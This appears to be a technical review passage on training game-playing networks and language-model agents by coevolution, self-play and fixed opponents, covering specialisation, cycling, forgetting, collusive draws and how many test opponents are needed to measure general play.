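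Chellapilla and Fogel give a standard error of 0.48 points for this rating, but that figure reflects only the order in which they counted the games. With 165 games, the true uncertainty is probably about 30 points. The games were still a much harder test of generality than playing one or two programs, because the opponents were people of many strengths and presumably many styles, and none had taken part in training. The experiment had no matching group evolved against a fixed program, so it can't show that coevolution was the better way to train.

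### What the search contributed

An eight-ply search plays reasonable checkers even with a crude evaluator. The network's output node also received the difference in pieces directly, which gave it an advantage from the start. In the first generation, the best networks relied on that difference plus small random weights.

To measure what evolution had added, Chellapilla and Fogel played the network against a program that only counted pieces, with a king counting as 1.5 pieces. They ran two matches of 14 games, in which the network played each side once from each of the seven possible first moves. Most games got stuck with both players repeating moves, and Blitz98, a strong checkers program, then played them out.

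| Match | Network's wins | Draws | Network's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search eight plies | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Both have two minutes per move | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The players searched to equal depth and differed only in their evaluators, so the first match is good evidence that the network had learned something beyond counting pieces. Chellapilla and Fogel estimate its advantage at 400 rating points, but they leave out the draws. Counting each draw as half a win reduces the advantage to about 265 points. A piece counter searching eight plies might therefore be rated roughly 1650 to 1800, enough to beat many people on the site. Much of the program's strength comes from search, with the evolved weights raising it to expert level.

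The second match tested whether the network justified its computing time. The piece counter was faster and usually searched two plies deeper, but the network won eight games and lost two. That result could easily be luck (Chellapilla and Fogel's own test gives a probability of 0.11), though they call it a decisive defeat for the piece counter. They could not identify which features of a position the network had learned to score highly.

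### Backgammon with a single champion

In backgammon, players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, and can send back an opponent's lone piece. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network to play it with hill-climbing, a method even simpler than a genetic algorithm. They kept one champion, which started with all 3,980 weights at zero. At each step, they made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won the contest, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

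The champion's weights changed only slightly after a loss because a novice with good dice can beat a much better player, so replacing the champion outright would sometimes have thrown away good weights. To reduce the effect of luck, the networks also played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped. At first the challenger had to win three games out of four, and later seven out of eight.

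After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a program that Gerald Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. PUBEVAL had no part in the hill-climbing. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times, only one of the new players was competitive, apparently because the contests had become stricter too early. They then made the contests stricter only when more than 15% of challengers were winning, and all ten runs produced competitive players.

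The same study compared fixed and evolving opponents. The champion and the challenger now both played a third network with the same dice, and the champion's weights changed only if the champion lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. In three sets of runs, the third network was a frozen champion from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. In another set, it was the current champion, so the opponent improved during training.

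The networks learned quickly against the weakest frozen opponent, then slowed down as they began to win most games. They learned slowly against the strongest one until their chance of winning approached 50%. The runs with an evolving opponent did better against PUBEVAL than all the others. The comparison is fairly clean because the learning rule was the same throughout and PUBEVAL wasn't used in training, although each curve averages only four runs. Pollack and Blair suggest that an evolving opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%, and that its weaknesses are less likely to bias the learner because they don't last. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

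In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*, Çakman (2008) found a much larger gap between coevolution and training against a fixed opponent, on a test that should have favoured the fixed-opponent networks. One population of 15 networks trained directly against PUBEVAL, with 140 games per network, and levelled off at just under 4% wins against it. Coevolved populations of the same size were winning about 40% of games against PUBEVAL after 2 million games.

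Training against PUBEVAL was therefore the worse way to learn to beat it, probably because it was too strong for beginners to learn from. The opposite happened with the fixed heuristic in Othello.

### Why dice may help

Dice force two players into positions that neither would have chosen, so they can't keep repeating the same few games. Pollack and Blair doubt that randomness alone is enough, because in Monopoly, which also has dice, an early lead tends to grow until the other players can't recover.

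A backgammon game stays undecided for longer. Pollack and Blair took positions from games that their final network played against itself and estimated each side's chance of winning by playing each position to the end with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, each side's chance usually stayed between 15% and 85%. A network that opens badly can therefore still win by playing well later, so selection can favor good later play. This is a conjecture, since Pollack and Blair didn't test a version of backgammon in which early leads were safer.

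Dice can't explain why training against an evolving opponent worked better than training against a frozen one, because both used dice. Çakman's networks also faced varied positions in their games against PUBEVAL and still learned very little. Varied positions help only if playing them better changes the result often enough to affect which networks are selected.

### Cycling

Coevolution can keep producing new winners without producing better players. Suppose a population of 100 contains 80 players that always choose rock, 10 that always choose paper and 10 that always choose scissors, and each plays all the others. Paper wins 80 of its 99 games, while rock and scissors win 10 each, so paper spreads. Once most of the population plays paper, scissors wins the most games and spreads, and then rock does. Each new majority beats the one before it, but against an even mix of the three, every player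 still wins a third of its games.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress that do not always occur together. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. The fitness score in plain coevolution measures only local progress.

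Every choice in rock, paper, scissors can be beaten, but a perfect player of a game like tic-tac-toe never loses, so it can't be part of a cycle in which each player beats the next. Three flawed networks can still form such a cycle if each happens to exploit a weakness in the next.

Chance can also make cycles appear where none exist. If three players are equally good and each pair plays one match, there is a one in four chance that the results will form a cycle. Pollack and Blair believed that their backgammon players formed many cycles, but their contests had at most eight games. Çakman saved a champion at regular intervals and played all the champions against one another. With 30 games per match, many later champions lost to earlier ones. With 200 games, these losses disappeared from the period when the networks were learning fastest. Çakman then played each champion against its two immediate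 predecessors for 10,000 games each and found no cycles.

This test would miss a cycle spread over many generations, and it covered only networks without hidden nodes. Its result is consistent with another of Çakman's findings, that fitness sharing and a hall of fame brought no improvement in backgammon, although both had sped up learning in small-board Go. Chellapilla and Fogel saw no cycling in checkers either. In that experiment and three similar ones, further evolution consistently led to higher ratings.

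### Forgetting and convergence

A population can also lose a skill even when the game has no cycle. Suppose most networks lose to a certain trap. Networks that set the trap win more games, and so do networks that avoid it. Once nearly every network avoids the trap, setting it has no benefit and networks stop setting it. Mutations can then ruin the weights that produce the defence without lowering any network's score, just as they could ruin play on the unscored boards in tic-tac-toe. If a later mutation brings the trap back, it works again. A hall of fame guards against this by keeping old trap-setters as opponents.

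Convergence makes such losses more likely. Selection copies successful genomes, so after a while most of the population may descend from one ancestor and play in a similar style, as Weaver and Bossomaier feared. A weakness that every network shares then does not affect selection until a mutant exploits it and quickly takes over. The number of opponents in a round-robin tournament is therefore a poor measure of how varied the training is.

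### Collusion in Tron

In the game of Tron, two players steer vehicles that leave walls behind them, and a player who hits a wall loses. In *Initial Experiment*, Funes used a genetic algorithm to set the weights of a simple network for this game. The players often evolved a "live and let live" strategy, in which each made a tight spiral as far from the other as possible, so the game ended in a tie and they split the point.

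Selection can keep players spiralling even though they have no way of agreeing to do so. Two spiralling players get half a point each, so a mutant that approaches its opponent has to win more than half of its games to do better. A clumsy attacker crashes too often to manage this, so attacking dies out before it can improve. Without attackers, there is no selection for defence. The population's score is stable, but its players have no experience of the part of the game where they interact.

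Ruling out ties would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair point out that a network playing itself could take turns throwing games by making poor early moves. They call this a mediocre stable state and argue that backgammon discourages it, because a few bad moves rarely give the opponent an easy win.

The scoring rule can encourage or discourage collusion. In the checkers experiment, a win scored 1 point and a loss −2, so two evenly matched networks that each won half their games would average −0.5 points per game, while two that always drew would average zero. Selection could easily have favoured players that avoided risk. The best network's 94 wins against people suggest that it didn't just play for draws, perhaps because some networks in every generation were weak enough to beat.

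### Replacing the population with random opponents

Chong and colleagues measured how unstable plain coevolution can be. They first used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their version added a middle choice, and each game lasted 150 rounds. Each player earns 4 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns 0.

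Chong and colleagues compared two methods of assigning fitness to a population of 50 players, running each method 30 times. The players earned fitness either from games against one another or from games against a new random sample of strategies each generation. Chong and colleagues tracked the top player's generalisation performance, measured against a much larger set of strategies. When the players faced only one another, this performance rose and fell sharply from one generation to the next. They attribute the swings to the population overspecialising in one strategy and then being taken over by players that exploit it. The large swings disappeared when the players faced random strategies instead.

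They repeated the comparison in Othello, using players that had one weight per square instead of a neural network and that changed only by mutation. The table shows the average share of wins at the end of training, with the lowest of the 30 runs in brackets.

| Source of fitness | Prisoner's dilemma | Othello, playing white |
|---|---|---|
| The population | 0.873 (0.553) | 0.758 (0.664) |
| 50 new random strategies | 0.900 (0.889) | 0.818 (0.771) |
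| 500 new random strategies | 0.909 (0.889) | 0.860 (0.818) |
| 50,000 new random strategies | 0.909 (0.889) | 0.893 (0.853) |

A player facing 50 random strategies plays as many games as a player in the round-robin tournament, so extra games don't explain the first improvement. Mixing the two kinds of fitness brought back some of the swings and did not improve generalisation.

These results depend heavily on what counts as good play. Chong and colleagues score a prisoner's dilemma game as a win for whoever has more points at the end, and a tie counts as a loss for both. They say the best possible player by this measure always defects. Such a player can never fall behind, and it fails to win only against strategies that never cooperate with it. Those make up one ninth of the total, so it scores 8/9, or 0.889.

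A player that makes the middle choice in the first round and defects from then on does better. It scores 74/81 (0.914) because its one concession leads some persistent defectors to cooperate later. That is also the highest score Chong and colleagues report for any run. The measure therefore gives high scores to almost constant defection, even though two such players playing each other earn about a quarter of the points that two cooperators would.

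The random-opponent method also has an advantage in this test because its training and test opponents come from the same distribution. In the Othello study by Jaśkowski and colleagues, a similar lead disappeared when the two groups played each other. There is strong evidence that random opponents make learning steadier, but the evidence that they produce better players applies mainly to games against other random opponents.

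### Sustained progress

Random opponents don't get stronger during training, and Nolfi and Pagliuca consider this a serious drawback because players never learn to beat strong opponents. They compared four methods that keep the opponents evolving, using a chase between two simulated robots. An evolution strategy set the network weights by estimating which changes would improve the score. The predator scored higher the sooner it caught the prey, and the prey scored higher the longer it avoided capture.

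The simplest method kept an archive of past winners, like a hall of fame, and each new robot faced ten opponents chosen at random from it. Another version removed opponents that were consistently no better than another member. In a third, ten separate populations contributed to one archive to make its members more varied.

The remaining method, Generalist, had no archive and kept 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations, it copied ten robots from each side and trained the copies against ten strong opponents. It then tested the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaced one of the worst robots only if it did better across the whole set. A change that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the other 70 would usually fail this test.

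Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times with the same amount of simulation, then played the best predator from every run against the best prey from every run. The maximum score for either side is 1.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of past winners | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive with weaker members removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
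| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved steadily against both earlier and later opponents. The shared archive did significantly better than the ordinary archive, which suggests that opponents from separate lines of evolution are more useful than successive champions from a single line.

Even Generalist did not remove every weakness. One of its better predators could catch most prey, but it spun harmlessly in place when one particular prey moved back and forth. A fixed opponent would exploit such a flaw in every game, but an average over many opponents can hide it.

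### Different weights, similar play

A population can contain many different genomes and still offer little variety of opponents, as with the equivalent genomes in dots-and-boxes. The prisoner's dilemma is an even more extreme example. With four levels of cooperation, a player that remembers one round can store its strategy as a table containing a first move and 16 replies, one for each combination of the two players' last choices. A player that always defects uses only the four replies that follow its own defection. The other 12 can take any values, so more than 16 million different tables produce identical play.

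Chong, Tiňo and Yao, in *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, tested whether more variation would help in this four-choice game. When they raised the probability of changing each table entry from 5% to 25%, the top player's average win rate against random strategies fell from 62% to 47%. The combined win rate of the top five players, assuming the best of them faced each opponent, rose from 74% to 82%. The extra mutation had produced specialists with different strengths rather than a better individual player. Achieving the combined rate in actual play would require a way to choose the right specialist for each opponent.

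Competitive fitness sharing looked far more successful, raising the top player's win rate to about 90%. It also raised the win rate against 20 especially strong strategies from 31% to around 90%. But the comparison also changed how players were selected. The ordinary population selected players by total points, whereas the fitness-sharing population selected them by wins, which the test also counted. Players in this game can earn many points by cooperating without winning, so some of the improvement may have come from selecting for what the test measured.

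Later control experiments in Tron tested the effect of keeping opponents fixed. One group of agents trained against 25 opponents, 15 of which never changed. These 15 were experts, meaning they had the best records against people. A second group also had 25 opponents but replaced them all every generation, and a third did the same with 100. All three groups were tested against 90 agents that had survived selection based on their games against people. After 500 generations, the group with fixed experts won about 50% of its test games, while both groups with changing opponents won about 65%.

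Changing opponents worked better than fixed experts, even though the experts should have been good preparation for the 90 test agents, which had evolved under the same arrangement. Having 100 opponents instead of 25 made no difference to the final result. *Alpha-Kitten* had more success with a large share of fixed opponents in its card game, possibly because their styles differed greatly, whereas the Tron experts were chosen only for their strength.

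Training therefore works better against a set of opponents that exploit different mistakes, that the current networks can sometimes beat, and that change as the networks improve. Researchers can check whether a population provides such opponents by comparing game results, but not by comparing weights. If two opponents beat the same networks and lose to the same networks, training against both adds little to training against one, however different their weights are.

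## Is the genetic algorithm to blame? The same comparison under other training methods

A genetic algorithm selects networks by their total scores alone, so unsound moves can survive in networks that win. This could explain some of the specialisation in the earlier experiments. The Othello hybrids add to this suspicion, because selection by the heuristic fitted them to it even though they learned their weights from self-play. If selection is the cause, a network that gets credit for individual moves should cope better with new opponents, even if it trained against only one fixed opponent.

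We can check whether the genetic algorithm is to blame by training networks with reinforcement learning instead. This method adjusts a network's weights directly, making moves more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones.

### Credit for single moves

Some reinforcement learning methods give every move in a game the same credit. One of the two update rules that *Alpha-Kitten* uses for its card game, GRPO, works this way. The network plays a group of games against the same opponent, and the credit for each game's moves depends on how its result compares with the group's average. If the network wins 10 games out of 16, each move in a won game gets +0.78 and each move in a lost game gets −1.29. A blunder in a won game therefore gets positive credit, much as it would under a genetic algorithm.

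The other rule, PPO, adds a critic, a part of the network that estimates the final result from each position. Leaving out some refinements, the credit for a move is

$$A = r + C(s') - C(s),$$

where $C(s)$ is the critic's estimate before the move, $C(s')$ is its estimate at the player's next turn, and $r$ is any reward in between. A move that lowers the estimate gets negative credit, even in a game that the network wins.

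But the critic learns from games against the training opponent, so it estimates results against that opponent only. The tic-tac-toe program described earlier opens in a corner and makes a mistake if the reply is in the opposite corner. A network that has been replying in the centre and drawing has $C(s)$ near 0. If it tries the opposite corner and starts winning, the critic's estimate for the next position climbs towards +1, and so does the credit for the move, even though the move is unsound. Against a perfect opponent, the same move would get −1. Credit for single moves can therefore identify which move won the game, but it doesn't show whether that move would have worked against other opponents.

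GRPO, the coarser rule, did not hold the card-playing agents back either. *Alpha-Kitten* trained every recipe with both rules, and all 20 agents that reached its final playoff came from the GRPO runs.

### Tic-tac-toe against a fixed searcher

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against fixed opponents for Qwen3-4B, a language model that reads the board as text and writes its move. For both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards, they trained one copy of the model against itself and another against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe expert used Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulations, a method that judges moves by simulating how the game might continue. The poker expert played an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

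Training took 200 updates and used a modified version of GRPO that credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. In tic-tac-toe the main reward comes at the end, so all the turns in a game still get nearly the same credit. The paper gives one set of results for each setup, based on 1,000 test games, and doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the copy trained on the fixed searcher scored 88 at tic-tac-toe when moving first and 42 when moving second. The self-play copy scored 75 and 32. But both were tested against the 100-simulation searcher, which the first copy had trained against. An appendix also gives results against a 1,000-simulation searcher, which neither copy had trained against. The table shows the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

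| Model | 100 simulations, moving first | 100 simulations, moving second | 1,000 simulations, moving first | 1,000 simulations, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.69 |
| Self-play | 0.51 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| Fixed opponent (100 simulations) | 0.76 | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

When moving first, the fixed-opponent copy gained 0.36 against the searcher it had trained on and nothing against the new, stronger one, so it specialised even though no genetic algorithm was involved. When moving second, it gained about half a point against both searchers, so that improvement carried over fully. Averaged over moving first and second, it scored −0.27 against the stronger searcher, slightly better than the self-play copy's −0.33.

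The seats may differ because the first player can profit from traps that a weak searcher misses, while the second player mostly has to block, and a block works against any opponent. Confirming this would require examining the models' moves. The stronger searcher is also not a very new opponent, since it is the same kind of program with more time to search. Perfect play never averages below zero in tic-tac-toe, so none of these models had mastered the game.

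### A new game is a different test

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models trained on fixed opponents overfit, but most of their evidence comes from other games. They tested each copy on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and a larger game related to each (Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and Simple Hanabi). Where a table entry has two scores, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second.

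| Game | Trained on tic-tac-toe: self-play | Trained on tic-tac-toe: fixed opponent | Trained on Kuhn poker: self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker: fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75 / 32 | 88 / 42 | 70 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74 / 3 | 63 / 29 | 79 / 22 | 76 / 16 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50 | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 31 / 15 | 20 / 6 | 28 / 13 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 58 / 28 | 47 / 36 | 64 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
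| Simple Hanabi | 30 | 12 | 29 | 0 |

The copy that learned tic-tac-toe from a fixed opponent did worse than the self-play copy at Connect Four and at both versions of Hanabi. When it moved first in Connect Four, it scored 20, below the model's score of 27 before any training. In the two poker games, it did worse in the first seat but better in the second.

The column of zeros may be weak evidence about strategy. After training on Kuhn poker against the equilibrium player, the model lost every test game of tic-tac-toe. Even a player choosing squares at random would occasionally draw against the weaker searcher. A reply in the wrong format loses immediately in the experiment, so the model had most likely stopped giving valid answers in any game but Kuhn poker. Yuan and colleagues call this a "strategic mode collapse".

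The same model also did slightly worse than the self-play copy at Kuhn poker itself, against the equilibrium player it had trained on. An equilibrium player is an odd training opponent because several quite different strategies do equally well against it, which gives a learner little reason to prefer one over another.

A model can transfer better to a new opponent without transferring better to a new game. The copy that learned tic-tac-toe from a fixed opponent did better than the self-play copy against a stronger searcher when moving second, but did worse at Hanabi. For small evolved networks, only transfer to new opponents is relevant, since a dots-and-boxes network with one input per line, for example, can't play Connect Four.

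### Big 2: a fixed opponent that taught less, even about itself

In Big 2, four players race to get rid of their cards. Patwa trained networks to play it against their current selves, against a mixture of their current and past versions, or against the rule-based player Smart. The comparison covers two learning methods, PPO and Monte Carlo Q. Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score after each possible play.

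Each network trained for 320,000 games and then played 1,000 test games against three copies of each rule-based player. Random picks any legal play, Greedy picks the weakest legal play that isn't a pass, and Smart also tries to save good combinations for later. Networks trained against versions of themselves had not played any of the three before testing, and networks trained against Smart had not played Random or Greedy. Each row shows the results of one training run.

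| Training | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO: current and past selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO: Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q: current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q: current and past selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q: Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

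Training against the current self came first in every column for both methods. With Monte Carlo Q, training on Smart alone beat training on past versions against all three opponents, the reverse of the order under PPO. But the leads are only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, and the luck of the deal in 1,000 test games could account for a gap of about two points. Patwa suggests that training against past versions wastes time on mistakes the current network no longer makes.

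The networks trained on Smart did worse than the self-play networks against every opponent, including Smart. The Othello specialists, by contrast, led against their own training opponent and fell behind against others. The networks trained on Smart therefore seem to have learned less in general rather than learned the wrong thing.

Part of the reason may be that self-play gives the network much more data from the same number of games. It controls all four seats in self-play and learns from every decision, whereas against Smart it controls one seat and learns from roughly a quarter as many. Patwa's explanation, that Smart keeps steering games into the same narrow range of situations, could still be right. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase one another, avoids the imbalance in data by giving each role the same number of training samples under all three of its training regimes.

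### Adding fixed opponents to past selves

Training can mix fixed and evolving opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* compares two recipes, A and A-plus, that differed in one setting. Both trained for 1.25 million games of Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game, against 30 fixed opponents and a growing collection of their own past versions. The fixed opponents included networks from five different learning algorithms, a rule-based program and a random player. In A-plus, the training program chose only among the fixed opponents 40% of the time, which accounts for most of the nearly 60% of games played against them late in training. Nobody logged the share for A.

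Only two of the four outside players against which A-plus did best were new, the two language models. The random player and the rule-based program were in the training pool. The language models won 14.8% of their games against agents from A and 7.3% against agents from A-plus. With 200 games per pairing, luck in the test games is unlikely to explain a gap that size. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the three A-plus agents in this test were all saved from one run.

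In the playoff among the 20 best trained agents, A-plus's average rank was 17.7 and A's was 14.0. The playoff was mostly a second test on new opponents, since A-plus had never trained against the other recipes' agents, although those agents had learned from similar leagues. It was also close. The champion won every match but only 54.5% of its games, so a low rank may reflect a small deficit in skill.

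A larger share of fixed opponents didn't reliably help. In recipe D, the only fixed opponent was the random player, and its share of the games fell to about 3%. Yet the language models won 12.4% of their games against D's agents, a smaller share than against A's. D also differed from A in other ways, including starting from random weights, but its result is evidence against the share of fixed opponents being the main cause of success against outsiders. The variety of styles among A-plus's fixed opponents may have mattered just as much, and no run varied it separately.

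### Evolving programs with a language model

*Beyond Static Evaluation* describes a search much closer to a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of programs and selects them by total score, but a language model makes new candidates by rewriting the code of old ones. The programs control teams of three in a maritime version of capture the flag.

The study compares three such systems, FAMOU, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, over 400 rounds of rewriting and with three runs each. All three systems started from the same hand-written strategies. The final programs played 20 games against each of five training opponents and five others that had no influence on selection. These are the average win rates when the language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

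| System | Five seen opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 0.743 | 0.617 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.780 | 0.342 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.688 | 0.312 |

ShinkaEvolve was slightly ahead of FAMOU against the five seen opponents but 27 percentage points behind against the five unseen ones. A drop from seen to unseen opponents is weak evidence of specialisation on its own, because the unseen five may have been stronger, but both systems faced the same ten. ShinkaEvolve's programs had specialised even though they trained against five opponents with different tactics and the language model could make purposeful changes instead of random ones.

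Unlike the other two, FAMOU added its own champions to the set of training opponents and doubled the weight of whichever opponent gave the current champion the most trouble. It also replayed promising candidates for 20 games per opponent, because scores from the usual three games barely correlated (0.11) with scores from longer tests.

The study's preferred explanation for FAMOU's success against new opponents is that its opponents evolved, but its control experiments are less clear. They used a different language model, ran each version only once, and measured a combination of win rate and winning margin against all ten opponents. The full system scored 0.521, compared with 0.450 without the new champions and 0.385 without the longer tests, so the more reliable scoring from longer tests may have contributed more than the evolving opponents did. FAMOU also used more computing time, because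 the study gave every system the same number of rounds rather than the same number of games.

Noisy scoring can't explain ShinkaEvolve's gap, however. If selection had picked programs that were only lucky, they would have done poorly in the final games against the seen opponents too, but they won 78% of those.

### Self-play can specialise as well

A learner that plays only itself also has a single opponent, though one that changes. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong. Its system, TactiCrafter, uses a language model to control a team of two characters in competitive games in Minecraft. The model's weights never change. Instead, the system learns by keeping notes between games on its current tactics, cause and effect in the game, and a guess at the other team's tactics.

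The researchers let TactiCrafter play five games against one built-in opponent, then tested it against that opponent and against others. They repeated this three times. In Dash & Dine, a contest to grow and cook food, it averaged 2.7 points ahead of the familiar opponent and 2.0 behind the others. In Mushroom War, a simpler harvesting game, it averaged 0.3 points ahead of the familiar opponent and 3.7 behind the others. Some of this specialisation is deliberate, since TactiCrafter keeps notes on its opponent in order to adapt to it.

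They then had TactiCrafter play 20 games against an identical copy of itself, and tested it against the built-in opponents along the way. In Mushroom War, its average deficit shrank from 8 points to 1.8 after 15 games of self-play. In Dash & Dine, its average lead of 3 points became a deficit of 5.2 after 20 games. Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the other team's strategy matters. Efficient mushroom picking works against any opponent, whereas a good menu in Dash & Dine depends on which crops the opponents use or destroy. Each average comes from about 15 short games with widely varying scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

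Networks trained by reinforcement learning have a similar problem. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that self-play in practice often means freezing one player while the other adapts to it, then swapping roles. Each player therefore trains against a fixed opponent in each phase, and can forget how to beat earlier versions. Even very strong Go programs trained by self-play have lost to programs trained to attack them.

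Training only against the current version of itself can still produce a strong player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in an online strategy game, with no past versions as opponents and a reward only at the end of each game. Patwa's networks also did best when they trained against their current selves. A changing opponent helps when its changes force the learner to improve at the game, but it can hurt when two copies only adjust to each other's habits.

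### What carries over to small evolved networks

Specialisation doesn't require a genetic algorithm. It also appeared in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in programs rewritten by language models, and in a system that learned only by keeping notes. These learners all had the goal of scoring well against particular opponents, and the theory of best responses applies to that goal whatever the training method. This part of the evidence should therefore apply to a small evolved network too.

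A fixed opponent should also limit learning under other training methods. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model sets tasks and another solves them. When the task-setter stayed fixed, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, and training both together eventually gave better results. The tic-tac-toe network was stuck in the same way once it had won both of its games against the lowest-square program.

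Before any training, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.40 against its tic-tac-toe expert when moving first, so it got useful feedback from a fairly strong opponent at once. A dots-and-boxes network with random weights, by contrast, would almost never beat the box completer. Strong fixed opponents are therefore likely to be much less useful for training small evolved networks than the *MARSHAL* results suggest, at least early in training.

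The games also differ. Shuffled cards gave the Big 2 and Exploding Kittens players new situations in every game, so they were less able to memorise a line of play than a network trained on a deterministic board-game program.

The genetic algorithm may still contribute to the problem, since random mutation can damage play on boards that never come up in training. To measure its contribution, a study would need to train copies of the same small network against the same fixed program for the same number of games, some by a genetic algorithm and others by temporal-difference learning, with several runs of each. It would then test them all against the same held-out opponents. None of the studies above makes this comparison. The dots-and-boxes study includes networks trained by backpropagation, but they learned from labelled positions, not from playing an opponent. If both methods reached the same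 win rate against the training program and the evolved networks did worse against the held-out opponents, the genetic algorithm would be partly to blame.

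## How to test for general play in small board games

To tell general strategy from exploitation of a fixed opponent, a researcher has to test whether the network still plays well under different conditions. The weaker tests change the starting positions or the opponents and require only more games. The stronger tests compare the network's moves with perfect play or search for a strategy that beats it.

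### Tests that need only more games

The easiest test is to start each game from a new position. A network that has memorised a sequence of moves will do much worse when those moves no longer suit the position. But a network that exploits one of the training opponent's usual mistakes can still pass, because the opponent still makes those mistakes from the new positions.

The opponent can also make some moves at random. This exposed the 7×7 Go network that had learned tricks against Wally. But most moves still come from the same program, and a player that topped the Othello League under this kind of test did badly against other entries.

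Testing against held-out opponents removes the training opponent's habits from the test, provided the new opponents play in a different style. A network trained against the box completer should face an opponent that doesn't give away boxes so freely. It should also face a weak one, because some of the specialists in earlier experiments struggled even against random play. A network can still pass this test by exploiting a flaw that the new opponents share with the old one. In the five-in-a-row competition, for example, the same distant move crashed several programs.

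A round-robin among separately trained networks adds many opponents that nobody has to write, and some of them may exploit weaknesses that a programmer wouldn't think of. Only games between networks from different runs should count. Even then, networks trained by the same method may share a blind spot that games between them won't reveal. The ranking is also relative, so some network will come first even if all of them play badly.

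A match between two networks is a poor way to decide which is better. Chong and colleagues warn that it can mislead if results between players form a cycle. They instead have both players face the same test opponents and analyse the difference in their results against each one.

### How many opponents are enough

Nobody can play every possible opponent to calculate a player's generalisation performance, $G_i$. Chong and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S_N$ of $N$ opponents, using the same probabilities $P(j)$ as in the definition, and take the mean:

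$$\hat G_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S_N} G_i(j).$$

Chebyshev's theorem limits how often this estimate can be off by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\left(|\hat G_i - G_i| \ge \epsilon\right) \le \frac{R^2}{4N\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $R$ is the difference between the best and worst possible results. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, $R$ is 1. For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

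$$N = \frac{1}{4 \times 0.05 \times 0.05^2} = 2{,}000.$$

This bound holds however the results are distributed, which makes it cautious. The average of many independent results is close to normally distributed, and using that fact reduces the number to

$$N = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the results, $\delta$ is the acceptable error, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so the largest sample needed is $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2$, or about 385 opponents. With either formula, halving the error takes four times as many.

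If a network wins 95% of its games, the variance of its results is only 0.0475, and the formula gives 73 opponents. But the normal approximation is less accurate when the sample is small and the results are this lopsided. Chong and colleagues use another theorem to bound the error, and choose 2,000 opponents for a version of the prisoner's dilemma and 5,000 for Othello as a reasonable compromise between precision and computing time.

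Comparing two players can also require a large sample of test opponents. Chong and colleagues compared two prisoner's dilemma strategies whose true scores were 0.42 and 0.31. The difference was significant in only four of ten samples of 50 opponents, but in all ten samples of 400.

In these formulas, $N$ is the number of opponents, not games. Playing 2,000 games against one program gives a precise estimate of the network's score against that program but no information about its scores against the others. The opponents must also be new, so a researcher who uses one sample of opponents to pick the best network needs a second sample to estimate its score.

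Even a precise average result can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one strategy in a thousand beats the network every time. A sample of 385 strategies will include none of these about 68% of the time, and if it includes one, the average will barely change.

### Random opponents can be too weak

The sampling formulas work for any distribution of opponents, but they don't help to choose the distribution. The easiest choice is to draw strategies at random, but most random strategies play very badly.

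In Weaver and Bossomaier's dots-and-boxes example, a box completer wins 99.63% of games against a random player, and a third-side avoider, which also tries not to set up boxes for its opponent, wins 99.69%. Each would need to play about 72,000 games before this gap exceeded its margin of error. When both play against the box completer, the gap grows to about 34 percentage points.

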